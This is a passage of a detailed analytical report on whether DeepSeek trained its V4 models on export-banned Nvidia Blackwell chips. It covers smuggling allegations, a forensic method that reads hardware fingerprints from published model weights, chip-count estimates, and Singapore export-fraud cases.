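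The Huawei chips on order should not be counted in DeepSeek's present fleet. A shortage of advanced memory was expected to limit Huawei's output of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand in 2026, and Huawei had other customers to supply, so the order could take more than a year to fill. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) likewise describes a plan for a site still under construction. According to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, Bloomberg had earlier reported that the site was in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing, and that part of it was expected to open by the end of 2027.

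The Huawei chips would account for only part of the site's planned one-gigawatt capacity, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Once the site is running, DeepSeek's total computing power will be much less useful for estimating how many Nvidia chips it has.

### Records that could fix the number

Accounts from both DeepSeek and High-Flyer would be the most useful documents for establishing the total, since DeepSeek's alone might miss chips that belong to High-Flyer. Liang has discussed a possible stock market listing, according to ChinaTalk, and a listed company normally has to publish the cost of its equipment and its rental commitments. At the prices above, the fleet that DeepSeek had disclosed by early 2025 cost roughly $230 million, while the fleet SemiAnalysis estimated would have cost about $1.6 billion. The value of computer equipment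 at the end of 2024 could be enough to distinguish between them.

Accounts would rarely list chip models, so investigators would need purchase invoices to separate H100s from H800s and H20s. They could use electricity bills to set an upper limit on the number of chips at a site, whoever sold them, but would first need to know where DeepSeek and High-Flyer kept their machines. The bills would be most useful for the period before the Huawei deliveries, when nearly all of the power would have gone to Nvidia hardware.

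## Reports that DeepSeek trained on banned Blackwell chips

Two claims that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips for V4 appeared before anyone had published technical evidence. In December 2025, The Information reported that smugglers had supplied the company with several thousand Blackwells. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither included documents.

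Nvidia has never had a Blackwell equivalent of the H800 or H20. President Trump suggested in August 2025 that the company might sell China a scaled-down version but later changed his mind, according to the Reuters story in Telegraph India. Any Blackwells that DeepSeek had in China were therefore almost certainly there illegally.

### The Information's report

The Information published its report on 10 December, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. They said DeepSeek had been developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells, which is vaguer than the 2,000 to 2,300 chips that PhoneArena gave. The chips had reached China through data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. Bloomberg did not name the countries in its summary, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* and The Decoder's *Deepseek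 reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* place them in Southeast Asia. Together they describe the alleged method:

1. A shell company buys enough Nvidia servers to fill a data centre and sets them up in working order.
2. The manufacturers that build servers around Nvidia's chips send contractors to check the installation and its compliance with the export rules.
3. Once the inspectors have left, dealers take the servers apart and send the hardware to China under false customs declarations, or in suitcases, according to Tom's Hardware.
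4. The dealers reassemble the servers in a Chinese data centre.

Such an inspection shows only where the servers are that day, so the scheme would work as long as nobody checked again.

The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight B200s to Nvidia's larger GB200 system, a cabinet of 72 chips. Smuggling 2,000 to 3,000 chips would mean moving 250 to 375 of the eight-chip servers. That is a lot to get past customs, but the smugglers could have split them into many small loads.

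DeepSeek had reasons to want these chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it had gone back to Nvidia after Huawei's chips could not handle training an earlier model. Eight days before The Information's report, DeepSeek published a paper on V3.2, the predecessor of V4, in which it said it planned to put more computing into pretraining. The Decoder adds that Blackwell has special hardware for sparse attention, in which a model consults only selected parts of a long text. V4 does use sparse attention, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, but the company had published the technique in 2025, so an outsider could have guessed that V4 would use it.

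The reported number of Blackwell chips would have been enough to pretrain V4. At 35% of its maximum 16-bit speed, a B200 performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Pretraining both versions of V4 took an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, it would need about 4.3 million GPU-hours, or 90 days on 2,000 chips and 60 days on 3,000. However, 5,000 H800s could have done the same work in under three months, so the calculation shows only that the claim is feasible.

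Liang Wenfeng's reported remarks to investors imply that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the early spring of 2026. If so, it could not have owned many Blackwells. DeepSeek had already disclosed 5,400 H100-equivalents, so adding 2,000 B200s, worth about 4,600 H100s, would bring its total to about 10,000, roughly the most his remarks allow. Adding 4,000 B200s would exceed that limit even if Liang had left out High-Flyer's old A100s.

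### What Nvidia and DeepSeek answered

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners, and had received no tips about them. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." Gizmodo pointed out how specific this denial was. Nvidia addressed one method of smuggling and did not say whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. Nvidia would also have seen no evidence if such a scheme had fooled it.

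In November 2026, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report on loan documents that placed a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Such a cabinet can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang had once argued that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg did not link the cabinet to DeepSeek or establish how it got there, but the report makes size a poor reason to doubt that much smaller eight-chip servers could be smuggled.

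DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (2025). CP24's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reported that by the release of V4 the following April, the company had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether they were subject to export bans.

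### The official's statement to Reuters

The official spoke to Reuters on 23 February 2026, while DeepSeek was preparing to release V4. According to Telegraph India, the official said the Blackwells were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The US government also believed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal it had used American chips. According to another Reuters story, carried by The Standard (2026), the official also expected DeepSeek to claim publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips.

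The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, adding only that US policy was not to ship Blackwells to China. Reuters described the statement as confirmation by the US government, which is too strong because it came from one unnamed official. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' questions.

Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. In 2025 Nvidia had publicly defended DeepSeek's use of lawful H800s for earlier models, but it offered no similar defence for V4. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" and to politicising trade. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the next day that the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. Neither the embassy nor Mao denied that DeepSeek had Blackwells.

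DeepSeek allegedly used Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, but the large data centre it is developing there was still under construction in September 2026. If Blackwells were training V4 in the region the previous winter, they must have been at another site, which nobody has publicly identified.

### Early access for Huawei

Reuters also reported in February that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but had not shown it to Nvidia or AMD. Two people familiar with the matter said that the Chinese companies had a head start of several weeks, according to The Standard. Developers usually share a major model with the leading chipmakers before its release so that the chipmakers can make it run efficiently on their hardware. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers, and Reuters could not determine why it had stopped.

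The decision is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted V4 to run well on Huawei's chips from the start, but weak evidence of which chips it used for training. Chipmakers do this work mainly for people who will use the finished model, and a company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then run it for customers on Huawei's.

Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. DeepSeek might also have wanted to hide any use of Blackwell chips, since Nvidia's engineers could have recognised software written for them. Neither explanation has more support in the reporting. Either way, Nvidia had less first-hand knowledge of V4 than of V3, so it was less able to vouch for the hardware DeepSeek had used.

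DeepSeek released the preview of V4 on 24 April without saying whether it had trained the model on Nvidia chips, according to Reuters reporter Baptista. Hours later, Huawei announced that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the estimated pretraining computation for the two versions. Even if DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash entirely on Huawei chips, it would have needed other hardware, or many more Huawei chips than Huawei's statement suggests, for the remaining four-fifths.

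ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia chips and that Huawei mainly helped run it. But it said DeepSeek had been "stuck using old Hoppers" while American labs moved to Blackwell, which contradicts both The Information and the official. It gave no evidence about which Nvidia chips DeepSeek owned.

The remark came in a discussion of 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell can process directly and Hopper cannot. V4 stores a large share of its parameters in this format, but that does not show that DeepSeek used Blackwells. Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports 4-bit numbers, and DeepSeek had a reason to use them even without Blackwells, since they take up less memory. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the format did not yet raise peak calculation speed on existing hardware.

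### How reliable the two accounts are

The official spoke eleven weeks after The Information published its report, so the two accounts may not be independent. The official could have relied on the same intelligence as the six sources, or one of the six could have been an American official. "Knowledge of the matter" could equally describe a DeepSeek employee or a dealer who had only heard where the servers were going. But the official added the location and the supposed plan to credit Huawei, which don't appear in the published summaries of the December report, so the government may have had its own information.

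Both claims appeared during a debate in Washington over whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its best Hopper chip. Trump had announced his approval two days before The Information's report, but shipments were still stalled in February over the conditions attached to that approval. Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage companies such as Huawei from catching up.

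Opponents of the sales immediately used the official's statement to argue against them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that companies "brazenly violating" the controls could not be expected to keep H200s from China's military. Saif Khan, who also served on the council, said reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short China was of its own chips and how valuable H200s would be to it (Telegraph India).

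An official who opposed the H200 sales therefore had a motive to speak. But the story was awkward for the administration, which was responsible for keeping Blackwells out of China. The official declined to say how it would affect any decision on H200s for DeepSeek. The allegation could still be true, but the political context is a reason to want evidence.

The Information's other reporting on DeepSeek counts in its favour. In August 2025, citing three people, it reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips, which fits Huawei's later statement about V4-Flash. On 3 April 2026 it reported that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips and would probably appear within a few weeks, and both were correct. Its January prediction that V4 would appear in the coming weeks was too early (The Information). But these stories were about DeepSeek's plans, which its employees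 would know, and a smuggling route is harder for a reporter to confirm.

The official's predictions had mixed results. DeepSeek did not say that it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips when it released the model, and Huawei claimed only part of the smaller version's training. DeepSeek had named the training chips for V3 and R1 but did not name them in the V4 paper, which fits the prediction that it would conceal them. But it did not try to hide its use of Nvidia hardware altogether, since it named Nvidia GPUs as a test platform and published software for them. The prediction that DeepSeek would remove technical traces was almost impossible to disprove, because finding none would have seemed to confirm it.

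The claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips was easier to test, because anyone can download V4's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that an analysis of those weights in November 2026 found patterns that match Blackwell chips. Such patterns cannot show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them in a country such as Malaysia. The public evidence that they were in China still consists of the word of The Information's six sources and an official who said only that Inner Mongolia was likely.

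## Hardware fingerprints in DeepSeek's published models

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published the first technical evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Using only the models' published weights, he reported in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that V4-Flash's starting weights were generated on a B200 or B300 chip and V4-Pro's on a GB200 or GB300. All four are Blackwell chips that require a licence to ship to China. The evidence is very strong for V4-Flash and good but less complete for V4-Pro.

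Until then, specialists had doubted that anyone could do this. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and described the difficulty of working back from a model to its hardware as a gap in US capability. A user on the PyTorch developers' forum asked, in *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, whether one could recover a model's random starting point from its weights, and was told no, partly because training changes the weights. DePue's method works because some weights keep their starting values.

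### Why the starting values depend on the chip

Developers set a new model's parameters to random numbers before they train it, a step called initialisation. If all the parameters started out equal, many would receive the same adjustments and stay identical throughout training.

The numbers look random, but a formula calculates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, a free software framework that many developers use to build their models, uses a formula named Philox on GPUs. Philox can calculate any number in a sequence from the seed and the number's place, without calculating the earlier ones. A GPU can therefore split the work among many thousands of threads, small tasks that run in parallel, without any of them waiting for another.

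PyTorch calculates how many threads to use by multiplying the chip's number of streaming multiprocessors (its main processing units) by the number of threads each can run at once. Each multiprocessor on these chips can run 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The multiprocessor counts below come from Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

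| Chips | Streaming multiprocessors | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The threads fill the model's weights in rounds, with each thread putting one number in one position per round. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* includes DePue's much smaller example of the effect. With 48 workers, worker 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, worker 1 puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

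| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 81 | Worker 33, second number | Worker 1, third number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

Anyone who knows the seed can calculate both candidates for position 49 and see which one is in the file. Position 1 holds the same number either way, so it doesn't help. Likewise, an H100 and a B300 given the same seed would produce the same numbers for the first 270,336 positions and different ones after that. The largest tables in a modern language model have hundreds of millions of entries, so nearly all their positions are informative.

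This can be useful because training doesn't replace every starting value. A language model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, including some tokens that never occur in the training text, such as the few that developers often reserve for later use. Nothing in training requires changing their rows, so these can reach the published file exactly as the chip first wrote them. Other weights change but still faintly resemble their starting values.

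### Searching six trillion combinations

DePue knew neither the seed nor the layout, so he searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of the two for one that would reproduce the surviving traces. He then tested the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search. A long enough search will always find some accidental match, but such a match should fail on the held-out weights.

He measured the strength of a match in sigma, or standard deviations above what chance would produce. If two unrelated lists each contain n numbers, the correlation between them will usually be within about 1/√n of zero. The strength of a match is therefore roughly

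sigma ≈ correlation × √n

A correlation of 0.05 would mean little over 100 numbers, at 0.5 sigma, but over a million numbers it would be 50 sigma. DePue could therefore detect a hardware fingerprint even where training had altered almost everything. A perfect match over 1.9 million numbers would be about 1,385 sigma.

DePue calculated that the best accidental match among 6 trillion attempts should reach about 8 sigma. That estimate looks slightly cautious. A wrong guess has about one chance in 1.6 quadrillion of exceeding 8 sigma, so a search of this size would produce such a match less than 1% of the time. For the six models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest results ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test he reported reached 20 sigma, so luck is not a serious explanation for any of them.

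A systematic error is a more realistic worry. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding rests on one inferred number, the thread count. If something other than a Blackwell chip could lead PyTorch to use 303,104 threads, DePue would have found a real pattern but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A Hopper chip can't produce that thread count because it has only 132 multiprocessors.

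### Tests on real chips

To check the calculation, DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on an H100 and a B300, using the seed he had recovered for V4-Flash, a nine-digit number according to NDTV Profit. He compared the output with 469 rows from the published model. The H100 reproduced none of them bit for bit, and the B300 reproduced 445. Of the other 24 rows, 16 were very close and training had partly altered 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

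V3 gave the opposite result. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving values, and the B300 could not reproduce them. At V3's width of 7,168 numbers per token, those values would be exactly eight rows.

DePue recovered the same seed from V3 and V4-Flash, which makes the two models easier to compare. DeepSeek apparently kept the seed in its software from one generation to the next and ran that software on a different chip. The shared seed also supports the search method, because a faulty method would have been very unlikely to find the same nine-digit number for both models. Kasanmascheff reports that changing the seed by one broke the matches.

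Unemployment Labs also read 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and all 24 readings agreed with the disclosures. That is a good record, but a method that failed one time in ten would still get 24 right in a row about 8% of the time. Nvidia disclosed that it used the GB200 for one phase of training its own model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, and DePue's reading indicated a chip with 152 multiprocessors.

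The method does not find Blackwell in every model. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it.

### What DePue found in DeepSeek's models

| Model | Released | Multiprocessors | Compatible Nvidia chips | Match on a physical chip | AMD chips excluded |
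|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 132 | H800, H100, H200 | Yes, H100 | DeepSeek disclosed H800s |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200, B300 | Yes, B300 | Yes |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200, GB300 | None reported | No |

The V3 reading supports DeepSeek's account of that model but can't confirm the most disputed part, that DeepSeek used lawful H800s rather than banned H100s. Both chips have 132 multiprocessors and would write identical starting values, so the match on an H100 is consistent with either. DeepSeek's engineering around slow links remains the better evidence on that question. A reading of one model also could not settle the allegation that DeepSeek had thousands of H100s, which concerned its whole fleet.

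The exact chip used for V4 hardly matters to the legal question, since the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 all need a licence for export to China. The reading also contradicts ChinaTalk's remark at V4's release that DeepSeek was stuck with old Hopper chips, at least for the start of training.

V4-Flash and V4-Pro have different layouts, so DeepSeek apparently used at least two kinds of Blackwell hardware. B200s and B300s commonly come in servers of eight chips, the type that smugglers preferred, according to The Information's sources in December 2025. The V4-Flash reading fits that account well. Nvidia mainly sells the GB200 and GB300 in cabinets of 72 chips, which smugglers reportedly avoided. DeepSeek could therefore have had another source for V4-Pro, such as cabinets rented in a data centre abroad. Somebody could also have got cabinets into China, as Bloomberg reported had happened with one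 in Shanghai.

### Could the chips have been AMD's?

The only other explanation DePue identified involves the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. It has 304 compute units, AMD's equivalent of multiprocessors. DePue ran a physical MI300X with only 148 or 152 of the units active and got the same layouts as on the Blackwell chips.

For V4-Flash he could rule this out. Nvidia and AMD chips compute the starting values slightly differently, and the differences remain in rows that training has not changed. Among V4-Flash's preserved values, DePue found 377 for which the two companies' chips would give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD, according to Kasanmascheff. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them.

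He could not settle the question this way for V4-Pro or the other four models. He considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to disable the same number of units on every chip that initialised the model. This argument is strong for the models with 148 multiprocessors, which would be a strange number to choose. It is somewhat weaker for V4-Pro, because 152 is exactly half of 304 and a developer might have divided each chip into two equal parts. But DeepSeek is not known to have used AMD chips for training, and it released V4-Pro together with a model that certainly started on Nvidia hardware, so a Blackwell is a much more likely explanation.

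An AMD chip would raise similar legal questions about how DeepSeek got access to it, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

### Starting a model and training it

DePue reproduced V4-Flash's surviving rows on a single B300. The starting values would be the same whether DeepSeek had one Blackwell or several thousand. DeepSeek could also, in principle, have generated them on one machine and copied them to another for training.

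Unemployment Labs is inconsistent on this point. It writes in its summary that the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", but in its list of findings it calls the six models "Blackwell-trained". Much of the press preferred the stronger version. TechCrunch's Fernholz began *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* by saying that the models were trained on restricted chips, then cautioned that other chips may also have been used in the training.

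The stronger version is probably right for much of the work. Initialisation is normally the first step of the training program and takes very little time, so a laboratory has no obvious reason to do it on different hardware. DeepSeek also used the same seed for V4-Flash as it had for V3, which suggests that it started V4-Flash with its ordinary training software and not in a separate experiment.

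But a laboratory can switch chips partway through training, because engineers save copies of the weights at intervals during long runs and can load a copy onto other chips. DeepSeek had reasons to do this with V4. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, as translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, attributed the model's delay partly to DeepSeek's move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's for training, and to a serious training failure in mid-2025. Huawei said that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. That is compatible with DePue's result, because DeepSeek could have started the model on Blackwells and used both kinds of chip during training.

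Some accounts give Huawei's chips a much larger role in training. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* describes V4 as trained on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company. It cites Huawei's confirmation that its clusters had "supported" the model, which need not mean training. DeepSeek has not claimed this. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, notes that press reports often describe DeepSeek as training on Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek's own documentation does not. If DeepSeek had done all the training on Huawei's chips, it would have had to create V4-Flash's starting values on an Nvidia chip and then switch to Huawei's, which is hard to explain.

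A new model can still carry the fingerprint of older chips. Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K2.7-Code in the summer of 2026 with weights from the Hopper era. A small part of the model matches a B200 or B300, so a check of only the older weights would have missed the evidence of newer chips.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also shows why the method can't establish where a chip was. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and also used GB300s in Thailand. Four months later DePue found that K3 matched a GB200 or GB300, and a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 of the surviving rows he tested. The match makes the allegation more credible, but a smuggled server in China and a rented one in Thailand would have produced exactly the same numbers. The method can't locate the chips behind DeepSeek's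 V4 either. DePue did not conclude that DeepSeek had broken the law, and the rules for chips a Chinese company rents abroad differ from those for chips it imports.

### How many Blackwells V4 would have needed

The weights don't show how many chips were used, so DePue estimated the number from the size of each model. He assumed that the type of chip that initialised a model also trained it, and that the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed. For V4-Pro, he estimated 2,000 to 2,500 chips over two to three months, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

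The standard formula for training computation gives a similar figure. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

At 35% of its maximum of 2,500 teraFLOPS, a GB200 chip performs about 3.15 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run would therefore take about 3.1 million GPU-hours, which is equivalent to about 2,100 chips running for two months or 1,400 for three. DePue's best estimate is near the top of this range or a little above it. He may have assumed a slightly slower chip, or allowed for the extra computation on long documents that the formula leaves out.

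Reasonable changes to the assumptions produce most of his wider range. The table applies the same formula to V4-Pro, with speed expressed as a share of the chip's 16-bit maximum.

| Speed achieved | Length of run | GB200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Three months | 710 |
| 35% | Three months | 1,430 |
| 35% | Two months | 2,140 |
| 20% | Two months | 3,740 |
| 20% | Six weeks | 5,350 |

A speed of 70% of a Blackwell's 16-bit maximum is possible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that DeepSeek trains with 8-bit numbers, and a Blackwell can process those about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek would need only 35% of the chip's 8-bit maximum. But with V3, DeepSeek reached only about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, so a figure near 710 would require a large improvement. The figures at 20% are plausible if DeepSeek's engineers were still learning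 to use an unfamiliar chip.

The same arithmetic gave DePue 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. This supports the 35% figure, but DeepSeek's engineers had spent a long time adapting their software to the H800, and nobody outside the company knows how well they did on Blackwell.

For V4-Flash, DePue estimated 1,000 to 1,500 chips over six to eight weeks, with a range of 250 to 4,500. The bare formula gives only about 650 to 870 B200s, so his estimate includes more than the formula covers. Part of the gap may come from processing long documents, which takes up a larger share of the total computation in a small model.

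His published numbers have also changed. Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*, reported about 12,000 Blackwells for the five largest training runs at the four companies, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives the same total and puts V4-Pro at 3,000. The best estimates in Unemployment Labs' own table add up to about 6,600 to 9,300. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the study's authors said they were not confident in the chip counts. These figures support an estimate of probably a few thousand for V4-Pro, but nothing more exact.

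DeepSeek could easily have afforded such a cluster. DePue used a price of $70,000 per chip, derived from a *Wall Street Journal* report on 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. At that price, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140–175 million, about what High-Flyer paid for its A100 machine in 2021.

The estimates fit The Information's report that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells, but they do not independently confirm it. DePue assumed that V4-Pro was trained on Blackwells, and any developer would need roughly that many to train a model of its size.

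DePue's estimates are harder to reconcile with the limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents that Liang Wenfeng's reported remarks imply for early spring 2026. The best estimates for the two V4 models come to 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, or about 7,300 to 9,700 H100-equivalents, and the chips DeepSeek had already disclosed would bring the total to roughly 13,000 to 15,000. DeepSeek may have rented some of the Blackwells or trained partly on other chips, DePue's estimates may be too high, or the leaked transcript may be wrong.

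### Outside checks and replies

DePue told readers that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked the results, but he did not name them, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Their approval adds only a little support, because both companies compete with DeepSeek and anonymous reviewers can't answer questions about what they tested.

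NDTV Profit wrote that DePue had yet to release his code and logs, while Soha described the code as public. Kasanmascheff reported that DePue was offering reviewers the scripts, rows and test outputs on request. He may have published the search code first and shared the records of the physical tests only with people who asked. By 14 November the public collection had data for five sets of weights but not for V4-Pro, according to an analysis by the site New Runtime that Soha cites. By then, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

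If the V4-Flash result were false, it would be easy to expose, because DeepSeek's weights and PyTorch are both public and a researcher with the seed needs only a rented B300 and an H100 for comparison. The V4-Pro result deserves more caution because it was not tested on a physical chip, does not rule out AMD hardware and has no public data. Published criticism so far has questioned how much the results prove about training and smuggling, but has not challenged the V4-Flash match itself.

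Neither DeepSeek nor the other three developers had commented in the coverage that The Vanguard reviewed. Nvidia does not appear to have answered the analysis either, and the denial that Mahadik includes dates from December 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had briefly left the post during the Megaspeed scandal, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He was speaking of smuggling in general and did not confirm that any of the chips had reached DeepSeek.

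The US official who accused DeepSeek in February had predicted that it would remove technical signs of American chips before releasing V4. DeepSeek left these signs in, perhaps because nobody there knew that an unused row could identify a chip. A developer could easily remove them by overwriting the unused rows with new random numbers, but the fainter traces elsewhere would be harder to clear. DePue found no fingerprint in a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have erased it, changed its software, or started the model on a chip that the method can't read.

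## Singapore: the sales figures, the fraud charges and the Megaspeed inquiry

Singapore came under suspicion in early 2025 because Nvidia billed about a fifth of its sales there, although nearly all of those goods went elsewhere. Singapore's police have since charged five people and six companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and the US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The two cases make it more believable that restricted chips travelled to China through Singapore companies, but neither has produced published evidence that any of those chips reached DeepSeek.

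### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in the quarter to October 2024. The share for the financial year to January 2025 was 18%, or $23.7 billion of $130 billion, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi (2025). That was more than the $17.1 billion Nvidia billed in China. US lawmakers had already singled out Singapore in a January letter calling for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

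The percentage is based on where Nvidia billed its customers. International companies often buy through a regional office and have the goods sent somewhere else. Nvidia said in its filing that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant", and explained that many buyers were American and European companies ordering chips for use in Western countries. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry passed on this explanation in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025).

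The Singapore government then made its own check, and Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of those chips went to large companies and the government, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). Tan's figure covers the same quarter as the 22% figure, so the two can be compared directly. For the full year, Voronoi gives Nvidia's own figure as less than 2%.

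In the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), Jamus Lim, a member of parliament who pressed ministers on the gap, attributes it to "legitimate accounting practices" rather than fraud. He warns that such a large headline number would invite foreign action anyway.

The explanation refutes the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's chips were passing through Singapore's port. It does not rule out smuggling on the scale alleged against DeepSeek, because that would be small next to Nvidia's sales. The 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have cost about $250–350 million, less than 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue for the year. The 2% that Nvidia shipped to Singapore was worth several times as much, and the goods it billed there but delivered elsewhere were worth many times as much.

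Nvidia's sales figures may also omit the trade entirely. The servers in Singapore's fraud case came from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, so the sales to Singapore firms would normally appear in those companies' accounts, not Nvidia's.

The 22% figure can't be updated because Nvidia has changed its method. For its 2026 financial year, it classified revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for 98%, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Singapore's share almost disappeared from the accounts, but that doesn't show whether the flow of goods changed.

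### The US inquiry into DeepSeek's purchases

On 31 January 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought advanced Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. NBC Los Angeles reported that Nvidia responded with its general assurance that DeepSeek's chips complied with export rules.

Singapore's trade ministry replied the next day. It cited Nvidia as saying there was "no reason to believe" DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry did not adopt that view as its own finding, and one day was too short for an investigation. It said Singapore's customs and police would keep working with their American counterparts.

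Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the US government was still looking into the matter on 18 February, and the House committee treated the inquiry as open in its April report on DeepSeek. US officials do not appear to have published a result since. It is unclear whether the State Department official's June claim about shell companies in Southeast Asia came from this inquiry or related to Singapore.

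This is the only Singapore case that concerns DeepSeek directly. It establishes what US officials suspected, but nothing published from it identifies a seller, a shipment or a payment.

### The fraud charges

Singapore police raided several sites on 26 February 2025 and charged three men with fraud the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore group of companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

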